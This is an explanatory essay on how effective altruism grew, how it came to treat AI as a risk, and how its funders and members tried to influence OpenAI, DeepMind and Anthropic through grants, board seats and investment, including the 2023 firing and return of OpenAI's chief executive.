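# Effective altruism's influence on AI companies, and attempts to shape AI from inside them

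## Effective altruism, AI risk and the ways a movement can influence a company

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how money and careers can do the most good. It formed in the late 2000s with a focus on global poverty, and later expanded to farm animal welfare and threats to human survival. Since the mid-2010s, part of the movement has treated advanced AI as a leading danger. People and funders connected with EA have taken jobs in AI companies, invested in them, sat on their boards and campaigned for laws to regulate them. People disagree about how much this changed what the companies did.

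### Where the movement came from

The usual starting point is *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972), an essay the Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote in November 1971, while refugees in East Bengal were dying for lack of food and shelter. Singer argued from the principle that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. For example, someone who passes a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even though it means muddy clothes. The principle applies however far away the child is, and whether or not other people could help. So a person in a rich country who buys clothes for show, when the money could feed a refugee, does something wrong. Singer considered donating the money a duty, though most people would call it generous.

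GiveWell's *Our Story* describes eight friends in the finance industry who researched charities in their spare time to decide where to give. They asked private foundations to share what they had learned, but the foundations refused. In 2007 two of them, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and started GiveWell, which evaluates charities and publishes its reasoning. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members publicly pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. It began with 23 members and had nearly 10,000 pledgers by its fifteenth anniversary (Giving What We Can, 2024).

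The movement turned next to careers. In July 2011, MacAskill and Ben Todd founded 80,000 Hours, named after the rough number of hours in a working life. According to the EA Forum's entry on *80,000 Hours*, the organisation at first strongly emphasised "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the pay. From about 2015 it steered people towards direct work in research, advocacy and policy instead. The most famous person to earn to give was the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried, who said he had gone into finance to make a fortune he could give away. In 2024 a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud.

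The movement had no settled name until December 2011, when Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours wanted a shared legal parent and seventeen people involved in the project voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism. MacAskill (2019) recounts this in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* and defines the term as working out how to do the most good with given resources, and acting on the answer. He deliberately left out any duty to sacrifice, which makes his version less demanding than Singer's. Many members are closer to Singer. In a 2017 survey that MacAskill cites, 56.5% of respondents thought of EA as a duty or obligation and 37.7% as an opportunity.

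Effective altruism has no creed to sign, and it is often unclear who belongs to it. People can take its money, use its methods or marry into its social circle and still reject the label "effective altruist", as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does.

The largest sums came from a couple, Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In 2011 they set up a foundation, Good Ventures, to give away their fortune within their lifetimes. Its partnership with GiveWell grew into Open Philanthropy, which became a separate grantmaker in June 2017 and named the couple as its main funders on its *About Us* page. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By then, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported, it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give more than $4 billion. Its staff choose causes by three criteria: importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how badly),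 neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how much further progress more money could bring).

### How AI became one of its causes

Singer argued that distance in space makes no moral difference. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, applies the same reasoning to distance in time. If people born a thousand years from now count as much as people alive today, and there may be an enormous number of them, then the loss from human extinction would be far greater than the deaths of everyone now living.

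Counting future people can greatly increase the estimated benefit of reducing extinction risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, that saves 8,000 lives in expectation (the size of the benefit multiplied by its probability). If ten trillion more people would live in a future without extinction, the figure rises to about ten million, which very few health programmes could match. But nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in extinction risk, so the estimate is only as reliable as the guess it is based on. Some philosophers also deny that people who never come to exist have lost anything, and on their view almost all of the ten million should not be counted.

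Longtermism explains why someone might care about extinction, but the idea that AI could cause it owes much to the rationalist community, an online movement that grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and tries to reason carefully from evidence and probabilities. Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI, far more capable than any human, could wipe out humanity. An explainer by the news agency AFP, published in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard in October 2026, described effective altruism and rationalism as overlapping heavily in members and ideas. Contact between the movements began early. *A Name for a Movement?*, by the blogger jefftk, traced the phrase "effective altruist" to a post that Yudkowsky wrote in 2007, four years before the vote on the name.

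AI risk also did well on a funder's criteria because the possible harm was vast and few philanthropists were funding work on it, though it was much less certain that money could help. Coefficient Giving says it began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, and claims to have "jumpstarted" the field. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016. In 2025 it focused its new work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work), which it thought companies might plausibly build by 2030. Some readers objected that the movement was losing its best general source of career advice.

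Many people in EA work on something else entirely. MacAskill credited the community with protecting 6.5 million children from malaria and sparing 360 million hens from cages in 2016 alone. Global health and poverty dominated the early surveys of members, as Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* recounts, while AI and animal welfare have risen steadily ever since the surveys first included them. By 2024 AI and global health were level at the top. Pedersen and Moss (2025), in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, analysed about 1,850 responses and found that the average respondent would give roughly 37% of the movement's resources to present-day human causes, 35% to longtermist ones and 24% to animals. The most involved members lean further towards the future: they would give longtermist causes 38.9%, against 29.7% among the less involved.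 (These surveys are not random samples. MacAskill cautioned that anyone who wanted to could answer the 2017 round.)

The same survey only partly supports the idea that longtermism produced the concern with AI. Respondents split into two camps on whether effects on the very long-term future matter most, and their average answer was neutral. One commenter pointed out that a person who expects dangerous AI within ten years needs no theory about future generations to worry about it, which seems logically right. Still, Pedersen and Moss found that people who rated AI highly also gave much more to longtermist causes, so in practice people who hold one belief tend to hold the other.

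The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and advocates who work to prevent AI catastrophes. It overlaps with EA, but many of its members have never had any connection to the movement.

### The companies and the four channels

A handful of frontier AI companies train the most capable general models. OpenAI, which Elon Musk helped to create in 2015, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, trains its own models and has released many of them for anyone to download. xAI, which Musk started in 2023, makes Grok.

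Coefficient Giving suggests that such companies might do too little about safety because the rewards for a more capable model come quickly and go to the company that built it, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall mostly on other people. Even a company full of well-meaning staff faces these incentives. People who want it to behave differently have four main ways to push back.

The first channel is the people a company hires. Few researchers know how to build or test a frontier model, and a company has to recruit from those who do. Once hired, they make many choices that directors never see, such as which dangers to test for and what goes into the first draft of a policy. Managers also have reason to listen to staff who would be hard to replace. 80,000 Hours uses this channel through its advisers, its job board and a headhunting service that it restarted and now calls "sourcing".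 But a talented employee usually helps the company build its products as well. 80,000 Hours itself gives working at an AI company as an example of a role in which a person could accidentally do a lot of harm.

A movement can also influence companies by funding them. A grant can pay for research that a company would not otherwise do, and an investment can get a new company started. Either may come with conditions or give the funder a say in how the recipient is run. A funder has the most leverage before it hands over the money, when the recipient has few other offers. That leverage shrinks fast once a company can raise billions elsewhere. Grants can also influence companies indirectly, by paying to train researchers whom the companies later hire.

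Formal power is the legal right to decide. A board of directors can normally dismiss the chief executive, and a trust may have the right to choose some of the directors. Unlike employees, people with these rights do not have to persuade the managers. But directors depend on managers for much of what they know about the company, and the board still needs staff and investors to go along with its decisions.

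The last channel is pressure through publicity, protest, lawsuits and legislation, which can make a practice harder to continue. EA funders had experience of this from farming. Coefficient Giving claims that its work has improved the lives of more than 3 billion farm animals, largely because campaigners won commitments from corporations about their supply chains. A law has a great advantage over such commitments because it also binds competitors, so a careful company need not lose business to a careless one, though companies can lobby against it.

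An inside strategy works through a company's employees, directors, investors or trusted advisers, while an outside strategy works through law, publicity, protest or competition for the company's staff. A donor can use money for either, by buying shares in the company or paying for a campaign against it.

### Exit and voice

Someone who joins an AI company to influence it and comes to dislike what it is doing can leave, or stay and object. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which examines how people respond when a firm or other organisation they depend on gets worse. An AI researcher who resigns uses exit, one who argues against a launch in a meeting uses voice, and one who resigns and publishes the reasons uses both.

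The theory is most useful for explaining how exit and voice interact. If a senior engineer raises an objection but will stay whatever happens, her manager risks only an awkward conversation by ignoring her. If she might leave for a competitor and take half her team, the company could lose months of work. The possibility of exit therefore gives the manager a reason to listen to her. The manager has to believe she might leave, which means she needs somewhere else to go and must be able to give up her salary and any shares she has not yet received. An engineer who is known to be willing to leave may get her way for years without resigning.

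Exit can also weaken voice. When leaving is easy, people leave instead of arguing, and those who care most tend to go first. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad despite competition from trucks because the customers who would have complained loudest had already switched to trucks. By the same reasoning, if the employees most worried about safety all quit an AI company, the remaining staff will be less worried on average and may object less.

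Staying also carries risks. Hirschman discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but remained in government, where their colleagues came to expect their dissent and discount it. A stronger version of this is capture, in which people who set out to influence a company come to share or serve its interests. An employee's shares gain value, her friends are at work, and she can always tell herself that her replacement would be worse. She may be right, but if she uses that reason to stay through every disagreement, her managers will eventually notice and her threat to leave will stop being credible.

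### What counts as influence

Accounts of EA and AI often dwell on personal ties, such as who lived together or is related by marriage. The AFP explainer in The Standard, for instance, lists several such ties around Amodei. These ties are evidence that people had the opportunity to influence each other, but a friendship or shared belief amounts to influence only if it changes a decision.

The counterfactual impact of a person or funder is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if they had not acted. For example, money given to a programme that another donor would have funded anyway buys nothing extra. This ordinary standard for judging donations can also be applied to a company.

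In a hypothetical company, the head of safety has signed the Giving What We Can pledge and once shared a flat with the chief executive. She writes a memo asking for six more weeks of testing, and the company launches its new model six weeks late. If the data centre was not going to be ready any sooner, the launch would have slipped anyway and her memo did not affect the date. If the data centre was ready, and the chief executive had approved the launch but reversed himself after reading the memo, she did change the decision. That would not establish that EA changed it. A career adviser may have persuaded her to take the job, but if the company's second choice would have written the same memo, the adviser made no difference to the launch.

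Influence is harder to judge in real cases, because nobody can see what would have happened without it. The best evidence available is plans that people wrote down before the decision and the behaviour of rival companies that faced the same choice. Testimony helps most when it comes from people with nothing to gain, but those involved usually benefit from either claiming credit or playing down their part. Some influence also leaves no trace, as when a manager drops a reckless idea because he knows the head of safety would object.

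Even when a movement changes a company's decision, the result may not be good. The extra six weeks of testing might catch a dangerous flaw, or might only let a less careful competitor launch first.

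## A grant and a board seat: Open Philanthropy and OpenAI, 2017 to 2023

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years and arranged for its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, to join OpenAI's board. OpenAI was then a nonprofit laboratory just over a year old. By November 2023 investors valued it at more than $80 billion. That month four of its six directors, two of them with ties to effective altruism, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who got his job back within five days.

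### What Open Philanthropy wanted

OpenAI had originally asked only for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded by offering general funding and a partnership. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), most of the benefit would come from the partnership, in which Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to a company that employed top researchers, was advancing the field, and was openly trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, it expected OpenAI to have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It also admitted that it could not plan well for events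 ten or more years away. It therefore preferred a close relationship with OpenAI that would let it react to whatever happened over betting the money on one line of research.

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their designers intend), analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. At its launch OpenAI had stressed distributing AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought keeping some breakthroughs secret might be safer. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreement with OpenAI, though it expected new ones.

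Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It had relied heavily on its technical advisers when it singled out OpenAI and DeepMind. Open Philanthropy was right to publish these ties, but readers could not tell how much friendship had shaped its judgement.

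Open Philanthropy planned to judge the grant by whether the partnership had changed OpenAI's actions in concrete ways and whether OpenAI's leaders still shared Open Philanthropy's views on risk.

### From Karnofsky to Toner

Very little public evidence shows what Karnofsky changed. In an EA Forum thread, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, an anonymous commenter who had looked back at some of the correspondence wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space" for safety and governance concerns and had encouraged the leadership to think about them. The commenter added that counterfactual influence on any board is hard to establish. That is fair, but it leaves Open Philanthropy's first question largely unanswered.

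Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined the board in November 2018. She also served as a trustee of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, left the board in 2021, the year she and Dario helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner joined OpenAI's board a few months later. She had previously worked at Open Philanthropy and was now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank that Open Philanthropy had helped fund.

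Two people with EA connections sat on OpenAI's board in 2023, but neither represented Open Philanthropy. Its grant had expired, and it could not tell them how to vote.

### A board with no duty to investors

OpenAI needed more money than donors were giving, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment but capped the investors' returns. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Microsoft, the largest outside investor, held a minority stake and had no seat on the board. Under bylaws from January 2016, a majority of the directors could remove any director by signing a written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

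In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who must look after the shareholders' interests. A nonprofit has no owners. In May 2026, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. He told the jury that nonprofit directors owe their loyalty to the mission and that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of their most important jobs (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). They may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. (Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but this part of his testimony was fairly standard.) OpenAI's directors could therefore delay a profitable product, or fire a popular manager, without wronging any investor.

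McCauley testified that when she joined she was "cautiously optimistic" about this structure because it could resist pressure from investors. But she said it only worked if managers kept the board informed, and they often did not. The directors had full legal authority over the company, but it had not told them about ChatGPT. Toner testified that she learned about it from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little.

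### Five days in November

Three directors left the board during 2023, leaving six. Three of those six worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (the president, who also chaired the board) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist). Altman and Brockman could be expected to back each other. The independent directors were Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora.

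Sutskever had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, he said he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). The departures gave him that chance. He told the independent directors his concerns, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever put together a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of turning executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In March 2024, the New York Times reporter Isaac (2024) revealed that Murati had also gone to the board herself in the weeks before the firing. Sutskever sent the memo by a form of disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way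 to make the discussions go away.

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley signed a document dismissing Altman and naming Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman on a video call around noon on Friday, minutes before the decision took effect. Microsoft also got almost no notice. The announcement on OpenAI's website gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board," and no examples. The four directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company within hours.

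Over the weekend, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying bluntly that it would be consistent. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think these were among them.

Altman and Brockman returned to the office on Sunday to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026), published in The Verge, describes evidence that includes 78 texts Murati and Altman exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning. In them Murati, whom the board had chosen to replace Altman, discussed with him how he might return.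 She told him the directors "don't care if everyone quits."

On Monday Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group and offered a job to every OpenAI employee. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned. Murati signed first. Sutskever signed too and publicly apologised for his part in the firing.

By the night of Tuesday 21 November the two sides had a deal, and Altman returned as chief executive on the 22nd. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the economist Larry Summers joined him, as did Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive who became chair. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct.

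### Was it an "EA coup"?

Because the board had explained so little, other people supplied explanations. The first reports, such as Courthouse News's, could only repeat the sentence about candour. Journalists soon described a company split between staff who wanted to sell products quickly and staff who feared the technology. A few days later, journalists reported that employees had warned the board about a breakthrough called Q*. Some commentators and investors concluded that effective altruists had seized the company to slow AI down.

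The vote count makes the simple version of this claim hard to believe. Removing a director took four of the board's six votes, and Altman and Brockman were never going to vote for it, so all four of the others had to agree. Toner's and McCauley's votes were necessary, but so were those of D'Angelo and Sutskever, neither of whom had a role in the movement.

The complaints also began with people outside EA. Toner testified that the process started when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns, and Field reports her saying that his and Murati's complaints had materially advanced the directors' own. Sutskever was hardly an ally of hers. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI, and that he remembered as praising Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, discussed her leaving the board with Altman, and at least once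 supported the idea. (This also gave Toner a personal reason to want Altman gone, although nothing in the testimony shows that she acted on it.)

Murati's complaints are probably the best evidence, because she wrote some of them down more than a year earlier. In a document dated 30 September 2022, which she apparently shared with Altman, she objected to "constant panic" about projects and people, constantly changing priorities and his habit of going around her. She also complained that the company's top goal was $100 million in revenue, regardless of how it was earned. Almost all of this could have come from an unhappy executive at any fast-growing company. In her deposition she called her concerns "completely management related."

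OpenAI's new board commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing. In March 2024, the review attributed it to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors. The review found that the firing did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024). The former directors gave much the same explanation at trial, citing a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight," as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

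This agreement between opponents is not decisive, because each side had a reason to play down safety. OpenAI would not want customers to hear that its directors had found its products dangerous, and the directors would not want to look like ideologues. OpenAI also published only a summary of the review. OpenAI (2023) said that Taylor and Summers oversaw the review and chose the firm, and both had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence.

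Supporters of the coup theory can point to the board's merger talks with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that, on the weekend after the firing, Toner told the board about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the directors. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea and remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended almost immediately because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. In a post quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, Toner denied that she had made the call happen and that the other directors had favoured a merger. According to Republic World's *OpenAI showdown*, Sutskever confirmed at trial that the board had met Anthropic about a merger, so there is no real doubt that the conversation took place.

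The call came after Altman's dismissal, so it is weak evidence about why the board dismissed him. A board that has just lost its chief executive and may lose its staff has ordinary reasons to talk to a competitor. But Anthropic's president was married to Karnofsky, who had once held Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board. At the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about each connection from Toner to Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky, the Amodeis and Anthropic. Relationships that Open Philanthropy had disclosed in 2017 were now being used to discredit directors who joined the board later.

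Safety did matter to the directors, because some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety. In a memo, Sutskever accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, needed an internal safety review. In 2024 Toner said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. McCauley testified that the directors doubted they could oversee the company at a time when "the stakes" were going to get much higher. A person who thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic will presumably tolerate less dishonesty from the man building it, so EA may well have made Toner and McCauley readier to act than typical directors. But D'Angelo saw the same evidence and signed the same document, so the evidence could persuade someone who was not an effective altruist.

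### How strong was the case against Altman?

The directors had collected serious complaints and checked few of them. Sutskever admitted under questioning that he had never asked Brockman or several other people named in the memo whether Murati's accounts of them were right, saying it "didn't occur" to him. The memo suggested that the board speak to certain employees, but he knew of no discussion among the directors about doing so. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge." He also called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

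WilmerHale reached a similar view. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the board acted within its broad discretion, but on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. In the same summary, OpenAI wrote that his conduct "did not mandate removal." That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if his conduct doesn't require it.

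Several witnesses repeated the substance of the complaints under oath in 2026. Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). McCauley described "a culture of lying" in which employees copied Altman (Lopatto, 2026). Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

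None of these witnesses was neutral. Murati had started a competing AI company, and McCauley was defending the decision that cost her the board seat. Sutskever had the most to lose by criticising OpenAI. He owned a stake in it worth about $7 billion at the time of the trial, and in his deposition he guessed that OpenAI was paying his lawyers. He still testified, according to RTÉ, that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's "consistent pattern of lying." His testimony is more credible than the rest because it went against his own financial interest, although much of what he knew came from Murati.

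On 18 May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI on the ground that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whether the directors had been right about Altman.

### Why the legal power failed

The board gave way because almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, not because a court or investor overruled it. In Hirschman's terms this was a threat of exit, but the staff used it to support the chief executive against the directors whose job was to restrain him.

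Many employees had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's firing put the sale in doubt. For some employees, this was the first chance to turn years of paper wealth into cash. The three independent directors had no comparable stake. It is impossible to say how many people signed the letter for the money and how many out of loyalty to Altman or anger at how the board had treated him. In the letter, they complained about how the board had handled the firing. Sutskever owned about $4 billion of vested shares at the time, according to Heath (2026), in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, but testified that he had not worried about losing them.

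Microsoft made the threat to leave credible by offering everyone a job under the same boss, with access to plenty of computing power. OpenAI's legal structure had freed its directors from any duty to Microsoft, but the company still depended on Microsoft because it could not train its models without outside money and computers. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in 2023, partly as computing credits. The American Bazaar's *Musk OpenAI lawsuit* (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyers played testimony from McCauley and Murati at trial to show that the company's leaders believed they needed massive outside investment.

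This also weakened Toner's argument about the mission. If OpenAI had collapsed that week, most of its researchers would have gone to Microsoft and kept building AI under Altman, in a company that answered to shareholders and had no nonprofit board above it. A charity set up to make AI safe could, in principle, do more good by closing than by carrying on badly, but by refusing to give in, OpenAI's directors would have lost what control they had over the work without stopping it.

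The board's silence made it harder to win anyone over. Employees knew that four directors, three of whom did not work at the company, had fired a popular boss and would not explain why, but not that Murati, the chief technology officer, had supplied much of the evidence. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind." According to Toner, Murati wanted the board to make the decision look legitimate and failed to see that her own support would have done so.

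Secrecy had been useful before the vote, when Sutskever feared that Altman would stop the discussions if he heard about them, but afterwards it let Altman give his version of events unopposed. McCauley testified that the directors heard he and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup." Sutskever had expected staff not to feel strongly either way. WilmerHale concluded that the board had not realised the firing would destabilise the company, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). Toner did not give a detailed public explanation until May 2024. A fuller account on the first day, with Murati's support, might have changed some minds, though perhaps not enough to outweigh the share sale and Microsoft's offer.

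### Was the seat worth $30 million?

Hoffman (2017), an early critic of the grant, argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that Open Philanthropy had lent OpenAI its reputation as well as giving it money. If the money did not matter much to OpenAI, he reasoned, OpenAI must have been getting something else, and the obvious candidate was endorsement. A funder known for worrying about AI risk was now materially supporting a company that was advancing AI. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, so it also showed everyone else in the field where the funder thought the important work was happening.

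Open Philanthropy had hoped that a leading laboratory would make safety research respectable. The grant could easily have helped do that while also lending legitimacy to OpenAI. A young researcher who worried about AI might have joined OpenAI because Open Philanthropy backed it, then worked on safety or on making the models more capable. Nobody has measured how many such people there were, so the size of the endorsement's effect is unknown.

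The case that the grant did little harm rests on OpenAI not needing it. The commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* described Altman's attitude at the time as a friendly invitation to join in, with "no worries if not." Open Philanthropy also noted that OpenAI had other significant sources of money. But $30 million was a substantial sum for a nonprofit of that size, about two-thirds of the $44 million Musk said he donated from 2016 to 2020. OpenAI would very likely have survived without the grant, but might have grown a little more slowly or looked for investors sooner.

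If OpenAI did not need the money, though, Open Philanthropy had little leverage, because it could not credibly threaten to withhold money that Altman was relaxed about losing. It took part in OpenAI's discussions for about four years, while OpenAI was small enough for one director's advice to matter. There is no public evidence that Karnofsky changed a particular decision, but he may have changed several that nobody has described.

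The grant looks reasonable as a bet made in 2017. Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI might become extraordinarily important, a possibility few other funders had acted on, and $30 million would have been a low price for lasting influence over it. But Open Philanthropy was wrong to expect that influence to grow with the company. Once OpenAI could raise billions from Microsoft, it had little need for a past donor's goodwill, and the directors' decisions held only if the staff accepted them.

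The attempt to use those votes also left the board with fewer people focused on safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified that she was concerned the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, The Mendocino Voice reported. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, and several of the company's best-known safety researchers resigned that spring.

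## Founding a competitor: Anthropic and its first investors

In May 2021 the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn led a $124 million investment in Anthropic, which had been founded that January. Tallinn had made his fortune from the video-calling service Skype, and he invested in AI companies because he thought AI might destroy humanity. He had already invested in DeepMind for the same reason.

### DeepMind and the ethics board

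Tallinn began to take the danger of AI seriously in March 2009, after four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky in an airport restaurant. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), he later invested more than $100 million in over 100 startups, hoping to steer AI towards safety. He wanted to "displace money that doesn't care." A startup needs money from someone, and an investor who fears the technology can at least argue for caution.

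DeepMind started in Britain in 2010, and Tallinn became an early backer and a director. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he said he had missed the first funding round and that his fund joined the next two, ending up with about 1% of the company. The venture capitalist Peter Thiel was the largest early investor, providing £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised, according to *DeepMind and Google*. Thiel said he feared that superhuman AI would take too long to arrive.

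Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, which would make a 1% stake worth about $6 million. The sale ended any influence the investors had. Google promised an ethics board to oversee the technology. The Guardian repeatedly asked who sat on it and what it discussed, but got only one answer on the record. In January 2016 DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the board had met, it was "progressing very well" and its discussions were confidential. Outsiders could not tell whether the board had ever changed a decision.

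DeepMind's managers also tried to negotiate more independence from Google. Their proposals included a partial spin-off and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Ajay Pal Singh, 2021). In April 2021 Hassabis told his staff that the talks had failed. According to Fudzilla (2021), which relayed the same report, an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. It is unclear whether this was the board from 2014 or a replacement. Either way, Google owned the company, and nobody outside it could enforce the promise.

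### Leaving OpenAI

Anthropic closed its first funding round a month after DeepMind's talks collapsed. Dario Amodei had led its founders out of OpenAI in 2020 over what he later described as a lack of trust in Sam Altman, according to CNN's *Why Anthropic is obsessed with existential risk*. The founders told Vox in 2023 that they had wanted to build a company that put safety first from the start. The two explanations are compatible, and the complaint about trust resembles the one OpenAI's directors made when they fired Altman. But Amodei was already running a competitor when he made that complaint, and OpenAI declined to give Vox its side.

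Press accounts differ on how many founders there were. Gulf News' *Who are the seven founders worth nearly $20b each after Anthropic's IPO?* lists seven, based on the prospectus Anthropic published before its stock market listing in November 2026. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy. Tom Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3, the language model that made OpenAI well known among researchers. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had studied how models improve as they grow, Chris Olah had studied what happens inside them, and Jack Clark had run OpenAI's policy work. Some lists add an eighth, Benjamin Mann, who also worked on GPT-3.

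### Who paid for it

Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI. Tallinn had offered to fund OpenAI's safety research and met its staff regularly, but had never put money in. He told Semafor that it was great to have a new company focused on safety but that "this is proliferation," because another competitor might speed up the technology. He invested despite that concern. CNN names Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune financed Open Philanthropy, as another early investor.

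Much more money came from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, which put in $500 million. CNN dates this to 2021, but Entrepreneur's *Anthropic's $81 Billion IPO Is the Biggest Ever* places it in the $580 million round that Bankman-Fried led in 2022. Akshita Singh, in *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*, also gives 2022 for that round, drawing on the Wall Street Journal and the data company PitchBook. Her figures for the main rounds show how quickly the investors changed:

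| When | Amount raised | Valuation | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $124 million | $461 million | Jaan Tallinn |
| 2022 | $580 million | $3 billion | Sam Bankman-Fried |
| 2023 | $450 million | $4.5 billion | Spark Capital |
| Late 2023 | More than $750 million | About $18 billion | Menlo Ventures |
| Early 2025 | $3.5 billion | More than $60 billion | Lightspeed |
| Late 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | Iconiq |
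| Early 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC and Coatue |

FTX alone supplied about 70% of the money in the first two rounds. No venture-capital firm led a round until 2023, after ChatGPT showed how popular a chatbot could be, and even then several firms were more interested in OpenAI. People connected with effective altruism therefore probably had a large effect on how fast Anthropic could grow in its first two years. The team that built GPT-3 would very likely have found other backers eventually, but those backers might have invested less or imposed more conditions.

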